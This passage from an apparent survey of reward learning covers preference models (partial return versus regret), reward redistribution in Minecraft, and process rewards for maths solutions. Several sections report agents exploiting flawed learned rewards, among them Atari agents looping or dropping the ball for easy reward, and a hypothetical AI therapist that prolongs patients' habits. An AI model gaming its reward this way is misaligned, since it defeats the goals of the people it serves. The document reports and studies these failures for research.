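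*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, describes the same shift from direct human judgement to learned or simulated substitutes. Other work, such as *SP3O* (2026), removes the reward model rather than the human judge and trains the policy directly on preferences between clips.

Tests with people have given encouraging but uneven results. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human ones. Scores on most tasks hardly changed, but one walking task fell from 108.1 to 90.8. People may also want different things from the same robot. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) deals with several users at once, but it simulates them and follows the B-Pref procedure for their mistakes, altering 16% or 28% of the labels.

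*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) points out that data from real robots often records only whether each whole attempt succeeded or failed. A simulated rater can't use that record to compare short clips from the middle of an attempt. Unless a person watches the clips, the learner has to rely on comparisons of whole attempts, so each answer covers many more steps.

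## What a preference measures (the delivery-van study, 2022 to 2026)

Christiano and colleagues told their raters to judge only what happened inside a clip, and their reward model assumed that they did. If people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends, the model learns something other than reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) tested this and found that people do look ahead.

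Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The total reward is −2 in both clips, so someone who counts only that reward has no reason to prefer either. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would choose the clip in which the agent gets closer.

### Reward collected and reward lost

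The sum of the rewards inside a clip is its *partial return*:

partial return = r1 + r2 + … + rn.

Knox and colleagues' alternative is *regret*, which adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available:

regret = sum over the clip of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)].

The asterisks mean that both values assume the best possible policy from then on. Each term is therefore the negative of an *optimal advantage*, which is never above 0 because no action is better than following the best policy. COACH's advantage can be positive because it compares an action with the agent's current policy. A best action has a regret of 0, and any other action has a positive regret.

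If every action has a certain outcome, the values in the middle of the clip cancel, which leaves

regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end)).

Suppose both clips start five steps from the goal, where V\* is −5. The clip that moves two steps towards the goal ends where V\* is −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The clip that moves two steps away ends where V\* is −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Each model's totals go into the Bradley-Terry formula, with regret negated. The partial return model predicts that people will choose the better clip 50% of the time, and the regret model predicts 98%.

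The two models can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, and the second shows a car escaping a likely crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, while the second has the lower regret. In chess, where the reward comes only at the end, partial return is the same for a brilliant opening and a terrible one.

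Partial return and regret can also differ because of luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket yields a high partial return, but it was still a poor decision and has positive regret.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

To find out which model fits real choices, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a simple driving game. A van moves around a 10 by 10 grid, and each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Coins earn $1 and roadblocks cost $1. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either one ends the episode. Participants drove the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers dropped people who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

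Regret predicted people's answers clearly better than partial return did, but it left much of what they chose unexplained. The average penalty per answer (the same logarithmic penalty that trains a reward model) was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the actual answer. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

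The researchers then split the preferences into training sets of different sizes, learned a reward function from each set under each model, and computed the best policy for it. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, regret led to a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both models always did, although regret usually performed slightly better. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve partial return's results, because without them its policies did worse than random driving.

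The map was designed so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most squares. That makes the regret model's success more convincing, since the model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour. However, the participants had just learned the rules and the exact payoffs, which raters of a real robot may not know. The outcomes of moves also didn't depend on chance, so the study cannot show whether people forgive a good decision that turns out badly.

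### What the answers cannot reveal

Even unlimited answers may not contain enough information to recover the goal. Knox and colleagues call a preference model *identifiable* if unlimited answers generated by it, covering every possible pair of clips, always determine a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They proved that the regret model is identifiable. The partial return model can fail to be identifiable in three ways.

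In one example involving risk, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should not. In both cases, a perfectly consistent rater who judges by partial return prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing. These preferences give the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them.

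A rater who judges by regret gives different answers. With a prize of 11, they prefer the gamble to the safe option even in a clip where the gamble loses. With a prize of 9, they prefer the safe option even when the gamble wins. This holds only if regret is measured in a way that excludes luck. The shorter formula, based on the value at the end of the clip, has the same weakness as partial return when outcomes are uncertain.

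Inconsistent answers can help partial return, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two outcomes are. But mistakes may be too rare to provide much evidence. If the numbers go into the Bradley-Terry formula unscaled, a rater would prefer the safe option to a win about once in 60,000 comparisons when the prize is 11, and about once in 8,000 when it is 9.

Partial return also fails when an agent can end its own episode because, as Christiano and colleagues had recognised, comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards. Adding 2 to every reward in the goal example changes the best policy from finishing quickly to never finishing, but partial return still predicts the same preferences. Regret predicts different ones, because walking to the goal is now a mistake. Knox and colleagues found that, in grid worlds where agents could end their episodes, partial return performed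 disastrously without a workaround, with both simulated and human preferences.

The third failure occurs with single-step clips. Their partial return is one reward, so it contains no information about the discount factor, even though changing that factor can change the best policy.

### Mistaking the advantage for a reward

Many systems trained with the partial-return formula nevertheless work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The usual method assigns a number to each step so that the totals fit people's choices. If people judge by regret, these numbers are optimal advantages, which measure how good each action is. The method then treats them as rewards and trains an agent to accumulate them.

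This mistake does no harm when the scores are exact. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so an agent that always takes the best action collects a total of 0, and no policy can do better. The discount factor makes no difference, because the best possible future total is always 0.

The agent may even learn faster. An optimal advantage equals the task's reward after shaping with V\* as the potential, so the agent finds out immediately after each step whether its action was right. In tests on 100 simulated tasks, Q-learning needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true rewards. This speedup may partly explain why the usual method succeeds, but it cannot explain why some of the robots in 2017 did better with a learned reward than with the true one, because the simulated rater in that test judged by partial return and never supplied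 advantages.

Errors in the learned scores make the mistake more dangerous. In the goal example, a step towards the goal should score 0 and a step away −2. If the learner adds 1.5 to both scores, giving 1.5 and −0.5, they fit comparisons between equally long clips just as well. But a step away and a step back now earn a total of 1, and an undiscounted agent can repeat them forever. Excessive praise can create the same kind of positive circuit.

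Knox and colleagues predicted that the loop with the highest total of learned numbers would determine the agent's behaviour. If that total is positive, the agent avoids ending the episode, and if it is negative, the agent tries to end the episode. Either tendency can be wrong for the task. They compared 1,080 agents that maximised the total of the learned numbers with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in 75 cases, and the prediction was right in 73 of them. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

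Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem, because adding the same number to every action does not change which one is highest. It also removes the need for further reinforcement learning. TAMER used a trainer's signal similarly. But this only makes sense if the numbers are advantages. If people judged by partial return, the agent would ignore the future and choose whichever action gives the largest immediate reward.

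A remedy that assumes less is to let clips continue after the episode ends, with the agent staying in a final state where the reward is always 0. These extra steps give the learner a fixed reference point. In 30 simulated tasks, including them in the comparisons moved the best score in each state closer to 0, especially with more data, but not exactly to 0. Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of an episode often remains.

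Their explanation also fits the common way of training chatbots. People compare single replies, and training favours the reply with the higher score without adding scores from later turns. If the scores are rewards, this amounts to an unexplained discount factor of 0, even though the conversation may last many turns. If they are optimal advantages, it is correct to consider only the current reply, because the rater has already taken later turns into account.

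### Rewarding a means as an end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about a similar mistake. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them only for her health. An assistant that cannot tell which might keep serving her vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

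The central example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it has a small chance of reaching a second state, the "means", where the reward is -1. From there it can stay or move on to the "end", which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state. The task never finishes, and the agent's goal is to maximize its average reward per step.

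Suppose the prize is 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose a reward model then makes one error and assigns the means +1 instead of −1. A full round now appears to earn 21, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the means appears to earn 1 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

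Marklund and colleagues then consider a learned reward that mixes true reward with V\*, the value of each state. They prove that even a small fixed share of value leads to the worst policy if the prize is large enough and the wait in the common state is long enough. In the example with a prize of 20, the value equations in their proof imply that a share of just over 6% is enough.

Ordinary comparisons can produce this mixture. Suppose people judge a clip by the reward inside it plus the value of its final state. If they compare single moves that start from the same state, a method that assumes they judge by partial return and scores only states will learn V\* itself, up to a constant. With longer clips, it will learn some mixture of reward and value.

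Such a mixture is dangerous only if the rewarding state is hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to revisit or stay in. Marklund and colleagues found a likely case in a 2018 study of Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Its learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so it stayed there and never went on to the key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with compulsive habits. If it earns reward whenever a patient resists a habit for a minute, it may keep setting the same short exercise, because a cured patient would stop coming.

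### Why one mistake is safer than the other

Knox's agents mistake an advantage for a reward, and Marklund's mistake a value for one. The difference is clear when both are worked out for the three-state example. (The value of the common state is set to 0, which does not affect the best policy in a task that never ends.)

| State and action | True reward | Value used as reward | Optimal advantage used as reward |
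|---|---|---|---|
| Common state, stay | 0 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Common state, try to leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means, stay | −1 | 18.6 | −1.19 |
| Means, move on | −1 | 18.6 | 0 |
| End, return | 20 | 19.8 | 0 |
| *Average per step, full rounds* | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0 |
| *Average per step, staying at the means* | −1 | 18.6 | −1.19 |

When value is used as the reward, the agent is rewarded at every step it stays in a promising place. The advantage measures only how an action compares with the best one available. Waiting in a place that only leads to the goal wastes time, so staying there has an advantage of −1.19, however promising the place is. An exact optimal advantage is never positive, so no loop can give the agent a positive total reward.

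A reward model cannot always learn the safer quantity from people's answers, though. When outcomes are certain, negative regret equals the partial return plus the value of the end state minus the value of the start state. The raters in Marklund's analysis use the same sum but don't subtract the start value. If both clips start in the same state, the start values cancel, and raters who judge by regret give the same answers as Marklund's. A model that scores only states can fit those answers only by giving high scores to promising states. A model that scores actions could learn the advantage, but same-start comparisons don't determine how high its scores in one state should be relative to those in another. Clips that start in different states provide this information if people judge them by regret.

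### When people do not know what is best

The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, yet one reason to build capable agents is to handle tasks people find hard. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how a false belief can corrupt the learned goal. Suppose a person wants a robot on a grid to reach treasure on the right, but wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge will reappear on the right. They therefore prefer a clip in which the robot moves left. A learner that knows the real rules and assumes the person does too will infer that something valuable lies on the left.

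Marklund and Van Roy instead learn two functions from the same answers, a reward r and a value V. They score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*,

r1 + r2 + … + rn + V(end),

where V represents what the person believes will happen next and may be wrong. The false belief about the edge goes into V. The agent can then discard V and use r with the real rules.

The test used two simulated people who had the same goal but different beliefs about the walls of a 5 by 5 grid. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to get close, even on such a small grid. At four seconds each, a real person would need nearly 17 hours. Comparing clips that end in the same state speeds up learning, because the unknown V cancels. The method also works if people judge by partial return, since V can then be 0 everywhere. If people judge by regret, it can recover the goal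 only when their beliefs are correct.

*SP3O* takes an intermediate position. It assumes that raters can predict how the policy they are watching will continue, which may be easier than knowing what the best policy would do.

### Learning the policy directly

Regret is also hard to compute because it depends on the best policy for a reward function that keeps changing during training. Knox and colleagues approximated it by preparing a set of policies in advance, which is practical on a small grid but probably not on a robot with a camera. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids the calculation.

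They assume that the agent earns a small bonus for keeping its actions varied, with a number α setting the size of the bonus. In that setting, the optimal advantage of an action is tied to the probability that the best policy, π\*, gives it:

A\*(s, a) = α × log π\*(a | s).

The learner can therefore replace the advantages in the preference formula with the log-probabilities of its own policy, and adjust the policy until it predicts people's choices. Suppose α is 1 and there is no discounting. If the policy gives the two actions in one clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.4. If it gives those in another clip 0.5 and 0.2, their product is 0.1. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. If the person does prefer it, training makes the first clip's actions more likely relative to those in the other clip.

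This replaces both the reward model and the reinforcement learning stage. It also removes the problem with constants, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together. Hejna and colleagues proved that the method finds the best policy if it has unlimited answers and people judge by regret. With limited data, they had to add a term that favours actions already in the recordings.

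They tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using comparisons generated from regret. With one comparison for every two clips, it beat a method that learned a reward and then a policy on five of the six tasks. When both methods learned from camera images with the same amount of feedback, they performed about equally well on most tasks, but the new method trained 1.6 times as fast and used less than a quarter of the parameters.

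Human preferences gave less consistent results. Hejna and colleagues started with sets of 100 or 500 answers from the Preference Transformer study and trained a model on them to label many more pairs.

| Task and recordings | Learned reward, then policy | Preference Transformer | Contrastive Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, mixed practice | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
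| Walker, partly expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, mixed practice | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |

Hejna and colleagues suspect that the low score on the last task arose because one person labelled the clips using rules planned in advance, which may not have followed regret. This is plausible, but it shows how much the method depends on its assumption that preferences follow regret. The method also requires knowing how heavily a rater discounts the future, which is difficult to find out.

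The method makes regret practical but does not answer the objection about false beliefs, so in the treasure example it would learn to move left. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) identifies a different source of error. If a learner treats all recorded behaviour as the work of the best policy, it can attribute a bad result to the environment when a poor policy caused it. The paper proposes labelling each clip with the policy that produced it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this work to train language models, and argues that people naturally judge behaviour by looking ahead and imagining alternatives.

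### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

If no preference model fits people well, changing how people judge clips may be easier than changing the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the delivery van again to test three ways of changing raters' judgments without changing what they want.

In the first experiment, 82 people saw each clip's partial return or regret displayed beside it. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but their answers fitted the measure they saw significantly better than the answers of 42 others who saw no numbers. The policies learned from their answers were usually better too. This is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate the numbers would already know the reward and would not need raters.

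A more practical approach was to teach people one of the measures and let them practise before they compared clips without help. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training made answers fit the intended model significantly better. Regret training also led to near-optimal policies more often than no training did. Partial-return training led to comparatively poor policies, so a better fit to the assumed model did not guarantee a better policy.

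The easiest change was to reword the question people answered about each pair. This moved their answers in the intended direction, but the effect was significant only for some models and settings.

Training is most useful if it carries over to tasks whose rewards the designer does not know. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore trained people on the delivery-van task, then had them judge a new task with different rewards, in which a spaceship flies to Earth. Partial-return training still worked, but regret training had no significant effect. People trained in regret also reported more difficulty staying focused and following the method. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game was too tiring.

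## Crediting steps from demonstrations (mining a diamond in Minecraft)

Comparing clips helps only if the agent sometimes does something worth preferring. On a long task, an untrained agent may never do so, and showing it what to do can be more useful. Minecraft, a video game about digging up materials and building with them, has been a common test of learning from demonstrations since 2019, when the MineRL project released recordings of people playing and ran a competition to train agents that could mine a diamond.

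The player starts with nothing, in a world that the game generates anew for each attempt. *VistaWise* (2025) lists the usual steps in order. The player chops a tree for logs, cuts the logs into planks and the planks into sticks, and builds a crafting table. They then make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, and use the stone to make a stone pickaxe and a furnace. They mine iron ore with the stone pickaxe, smelt it in the furnace, and use the iron to make an iron pickaxe, the only one of the three that can mine a diamond.

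An experienced player needs about 20 minutes to mine a diamond, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second. To get even one log, a player already facing a tree must hold the attack button for 60 actions in a row, according to *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022). An agent that presses the button at random half the time would do this about once in a billion billion tries.

If only the diamond earns a reward, the agent learns little even from a lucky success. The undiscounted return gives every mistake along the way full credit for the diamond, while a discount factor of 0.999 shrinks a reward 24,000 steps away to less than a ten-billionth of its value.

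### Paying for changes in a prediction

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, proposed moving the late reward to the steps that earned it. They train a network, g, to predict an episode's final return from the steps taken so far. Each step's credit is the change in that prediction:

credit for step t = g(steps 1 to t) − g(steps 1 to t − 1).

The prediction before the first step counts as 0. After the last step, the agent receives a correction equal to the actual return minus the final prediction.

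Suppose a diamond is worth 100 and the network makes these (invented) predictions:

| Event | Predicted return afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Chops a tree | 2 | +2 |
| Makes a wooden pickaxe | 8 | +6 |
| Picks flowers | 8 | 0 |
| Makes an iron pickaxe | 45 | +37 |
| Falls and is badly hurt | 35 | −10 |
| Mines a diamond | 96 | +61 |
| Episode ends with a return of 100 | | +4 |

The credits add up to 100 because the predictions in the middle cancel, as potentials do in reward shaping. If the agent had died in lava just after making the iron pickaxe, the prediction would have dropped from 45 to 0, giving the death a credit of −45 and bringing the total to 0. The pickaxe would still have kept its credit of 37, so the agent can learn from the good parts of a failed attempt.

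This method moves the task reward, whereas shaping leaves it in place. Each episode's total reward stays the same, so the best policies do too, no matter how poor the predictions are. This requires a discount factor of 1, because otherwise moving a reward earlier would make it worth more.

Good predictions make learning much easier. With a perfect predictor, the agent in the key task would receive a credit of 10 as soon as it took the key, and none in the corridor or at the door. No action would then affect the expected credit at any later step, so the agent could judge each action by its average immediate credit.

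Bad predictions produce spurious rewards because any change in g counts as credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore use an LSTM, a network with a memory that it updates as it reads a sequence. Its prediction tends to stay constant until something worth storing happens. A network without memory has to predict the return from scratch at every step, so its errors are less likely to cancel.

In one test of RUDDER, an agent could either run away from a bomb and collect small rewards immediately, or defuse the bomb first, which gave a reward of 1,000 half of the time, but only at the end. RUDDER learned to defuse the bomb in fewer episodes than any of the standard methods, and its advantage grew as the delay got longer. Its results on 52 Atari games were more modest, with a higher final score than the same algorithm without redistribution in 29 games and a lower one in 23. It helped most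 in games where rewards come late, such as Bowling, where it moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn that the LSTM takes extra time to train and works poorly on very long sequences. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) reviews some later methods that avoid predicting the return step by step. Some fit a reward to every step so that the rewards sum to the return, and others spread the return evenly across the steps.

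### Aligning ten recordings

The predictor can't help an agent find its first diamond, because it needs examples of high returns. In Minecraft, only people could supply them. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) replaced the LSTM with a method borrowed from biology that needs far fewer examples.

Related proteins in different species share the stretches that matter for their function, while the rest varies. Biologists find these stretches by writing the sequences one above another and inserting gaps until similar parts line up. Patil and colleagues did the same with recordings of people playing. Three short (invented) recordings might line up like this:

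| Player | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | log | – | wooden pickaxe | torch | iron pickaxe | diamond |
| B | log | wool | wooden pickaxe | torch | iron pickaxe | diamond |
| C | log | – | wooden pickaxe | torch | iron pickaxe | diamond |

Lining up two events of the same kind scores 1/p, where p is that kind's share of all recorded events. A match scores 50 if the kind makes up 2% of recorded events, but only 4 if it makes up 25%. Lining up two events of different kinds typically lowers the score slightly. A standard biology program searches for the arrangement with the highest total score, which gives a profile of the events the players shared.

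After each new event in the agent's play, the program aligns the attempt so far with the profile. The credit for that event is the change in the alignment score, scaled. The final correction works as in RUDDER, so the credits again add up to the original return.

For Minecraft, Patil and colleagues grouped changes in the player's inventory into 19 kinds of event. The MineRL dataset held 117 recordings of the task, 67 of which ended with a diamond, and they aligned the ten shortest of those 67. They set a sub-goal wherever the resulting profile assigned a high reward, which divided the task into 31 parts. A separate agent learned each part, first by imitating the players and then by practising, and a main agent ran these agents in turn.

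The system mined a diamond in 0.1% of attempts. Mining one required a chain of 31 parts to succeed, so this rate implies that the parts worked about 80% of the time on average. If each part had worked half the time, the system would have mined a diamond less than once in a billion attempts. The later parts were weaker because the agent could practise them only after completing all the earlier ones.

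None of the nine competition entries in the comparison got a diamond, although the competition also rewarded agents for intermediate items. Align-RUDDER was run outside the competition with the same limit of 8 million steps, and was rewarded only for the diamond. Another method, ForgER++, got a diamond in 0.0667% of attempts, but it had no step limit and used sub-goals from a hand-written rule.

The figure of ten demonstrations probably understates the human contribution. All ten aligned recordings ended with a diamond, but Patil and colleagues say that there was less to imitate for later parts of the task because not all demonstrations reached them. The imitation stage therefore seems to have used more of the dataset.

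A cleaner test used a corridor in which the agent had to collect a key and then open a chest. With two, five or ten training episodes, alignment gave above-average credit to the important actions 96% of the time, compared with 46% for the LSTM.

### Habits that look like necessities

All three players in the invented example made a torch to see where they were going, though mining a diamond doesn't require one. The profile can't separate habits that players share from steps that the task requires, so it rewards both.

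The theorem limits the harm from crediting an unnecessary step such as the torch. If the torch earns 10 of the 100 points, an agent that skips it and still finds a diamond receives those 10 points in the final correction. The best policy stays the same, as Patil and colleagues stress, though learning may be no faster. But if a system makes the torch a sub-goal, the agent can fail at it. If the agent completes each sub-goal 80% of the time, one unnecessary sub-goal would reduce the number of diamonds it finds by a fifth.

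Other steps are common because they accompany success without causing it. Anyone who digs deep enough to find a diamond picks up a lot of dirt on the way. Players who never find one pick up dirt too, but Align-RUDDER cannot learn this because it aligns only successful recordings. An LSTM trained on failures as well could learn that dirt does not raise the expected return. The 1/p rule reduces the reward for something as frequent as dirt, but it also increases the reward for a rare habit.

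Choosing the shortest recordings probably removes some detours, but it also favours players who happened to start near a cave. The method also assumes that everyone follows roughly the same plan. If the players' routes share no events, the alignment identifies no steps to reward, and the whole reward is again given at the end of the episode.

### A large stock of video, or a list of milestones

OpenAI's Video PreTraining used far more human play. Baker and colleagues gathered about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet and kept roughly 70,000 hours of clean footage. Videos don't record which keys the player pressed, so contractors played for 1,962 hours while software logged their keys and mouse movements. A network trained on these logs inferred each action from the frames before and after it, and got 90.6% of key presses right. This network then labelled the internet videos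 with actions. Training a second network to imitate the labelled videos took about nine days on 720 GPUs.

The agent trained by imitation alone made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Baker and colleagues then trained it further on videos of the early game, followed by reinforcement learning over 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, more than twenty years of play. During reinforcement learning, the agent received a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, with larger rewards for later items.

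The agent mined a diamond in almost 20% of episodes and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal did so in 15% and 12%. An agent that practised with the same rewards but without any imitation never learned to collect logs reliably. Imitating the videos therefore made the rewards reachable, while the list of items provided much of the credit assignment. Imitation also had to remain part of the training. When Baker and colleagues removed a penalty for straying from the imitation policy, the agent got no further than making crafting tables, probably because it lost later skills before it could use them.

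DreamerV3 learned to mine diamonds without any recordings. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) had the agent learn a model of how the game responds to its actions, then practise mostly inside that model. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, each using one GPU for nine days.

People still contributed to what the paper describes as learning "from scratch". They listed 12 milestones that lead to the diamond, which the agent was rewarded for reaching. In doing so, they did by hand what Align-RUDDER tries to do automatically. Such a list takes much less work to produce than 70,000 hours of video, but it requires someone who understands the task. The list was not enough on its own, since the other algorithms that Hafner and colleagues tested got as far as the iron pickaxe but never found a diamond. DreamerV3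 also had easier controls than Video PreTraining. It could break blocks faster and craft an item with a single command instead of dragging materials around a menu.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a newer system from the same line of research. Dreamer 4 learned only from the 2,541 hours of contractor play in the Video PreTraining dataset and never practised in the real game. It trained inside its learned world model, using rewards for 20 tasks, which the researchers derived from events already logged in the recordings.

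| System | Human play | What earned reward | Practice in the game | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align-RUDDER | 10 recordings aligned | the diamond | up to 8 million steps | 0.1% of attempts |
| Video PreTraining | about 70,000 hours of video, 1,962 hours logged | each item | 14 billion frames | almost 20% of 10-minute episodes |
| DreamerV3 | none | 12 milestones | 100 million steps | found in every training run |
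| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours logged | 20 logged tasks | none | 0.7% of 60-minute episodes |

Dreamer 4 and Video PreTraining used a mouse and keyboard, while the other two had simplified controls, so the last column is not a ranking. The fairest comparison for Dreamer 4 is the version of Video PreTraining that only imitates, which mostly got no further than sticks despite using about 100 times as much data. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for a large vision-language model trained to imitate the same recordings.

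Dreamer 4 also addresses a bias that can come from training only on successes. A model of the game that learns only from successful play may predict that every plan works. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained the policy to imitate stretches in which a player completed a task, but trained the game model on a sample of all the play, whether or not it was successful.

Language models can now supply some of the knowledge that used to come from demonstrators. In *ARM-FM* (2025), a general-purpose AI model generated the intermediate rewards for a similar diamond task in an open-source game. A standard algorithm learned the whole sequence of steps with these rewards and made almost no progress without them. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (Tang, Allen and colleagues, 2026) also used no expert demonstrations. A language model described stretches of the agent's own play,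 and the agent learned from these descriptions to follow instructions. Another model then planned the route to the diamond. This worked better than using the same agent without instructions.

Mining a diamond is no longer near the limit of what AI can do. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that language-model agents completed the whole game, which ends with killing a dragon, for about $810.

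### Adding demonstrations to comparisons

Demonstrations can also reduce the number of comparisons people have to make. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested combining demonstrations with comparisons on nine games. An expert game tester played three to nine episodes of each. The agent began by imitating these, then improved using a reward model trained on comparisons between clips, as in the 2017 work. In some runs, the program also labeled some comparisons automatically, by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's and marking the expert's as better.

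Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. With demonstrations, automatically generated labels and 3,400 comparisons, even the worst of the nine games did better than the median game with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 labels an hour, at which the 3,400 extra comparisons would take about four and a half hours. The demonstrations took between 12 and 84 minutes per game. But most of the labels came from a simulated rater, so these hours are estimates.

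Demonstrations helped most in games where an untrained agent does nothing worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In Qbert, an agent trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outperformed one trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, often a single episode, was enough for a clear improvement.

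In other games, the expert held the agents back. The expert averaged 641 points in Enduro. Agents reached about 1,600 without demonstrations, but only about 1,200 with demonstrations and automatic labels. In Breakout, the best tactic is to tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball around behind it. The expert never did this, so always labeling the expert's clips as better made the agents worse.

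When the pressure to imitate was gradually removed, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. A designer would therefore need to know in advance whether the demonstrator is worth copying. Private Eye was also unusual because pure imitation beat imitation plus comparisons unless the free labels were included.

Ibarz and colleagues also had contractors compare clips, and in three games their labels led to clearly worse play than simulated labels did. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This was meant to encourage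 exploration, but it created "reward pits", places where the agent kept repeating the same fruitless movements. Demonstrations guided exploration more reliably, perhaps because they continue past the promising spot.

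## Labelling each step of a solution (mathematics by language models, 2022 to 2026)

A language model that solves a mathematics problem in writing also takes a long sequence of actions, and one mistake can make everything after it wrong. A person can read a written solution slowly, unlike a clip from a game, and so can often say exactly where it went wrong.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a Hungarian school exam. The first term of an arithmetic sequence is 18, the first six terms have the same sum as the first seven, and the student must find the 13th term. The seventh term must be 0, so each term is 3 less than the last and the answer is −18. One model got the sum of the first six terms wrong in its second step and ended with −8. An outcome reward gives the whole solution a score of 0, while a process reward scores each step separately, so the first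 step can earn full marks and the second none.

### Right answers and right reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of reward on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It measured two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. The reasoning error (trace error in the paper) is the share of correctly answered problems in which people found at least one wrong step. In one example of a reasoning error, a man uses 6 face masks a day and the model had to find how many he uses in two days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled 6 and got the right answer.

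Raters saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps as incorrect. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of the data because raters disagreed too often or problems were ambiguous. This left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

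They used these labels to train a process reward model, which predicts after each step whether the reasoning so far is correct. An outcome reward model instead predicts after each step whether the final answer will be right. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, that prediction is an estimate of V. The language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

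| How the model learned | How it chose an answer | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, keeping solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
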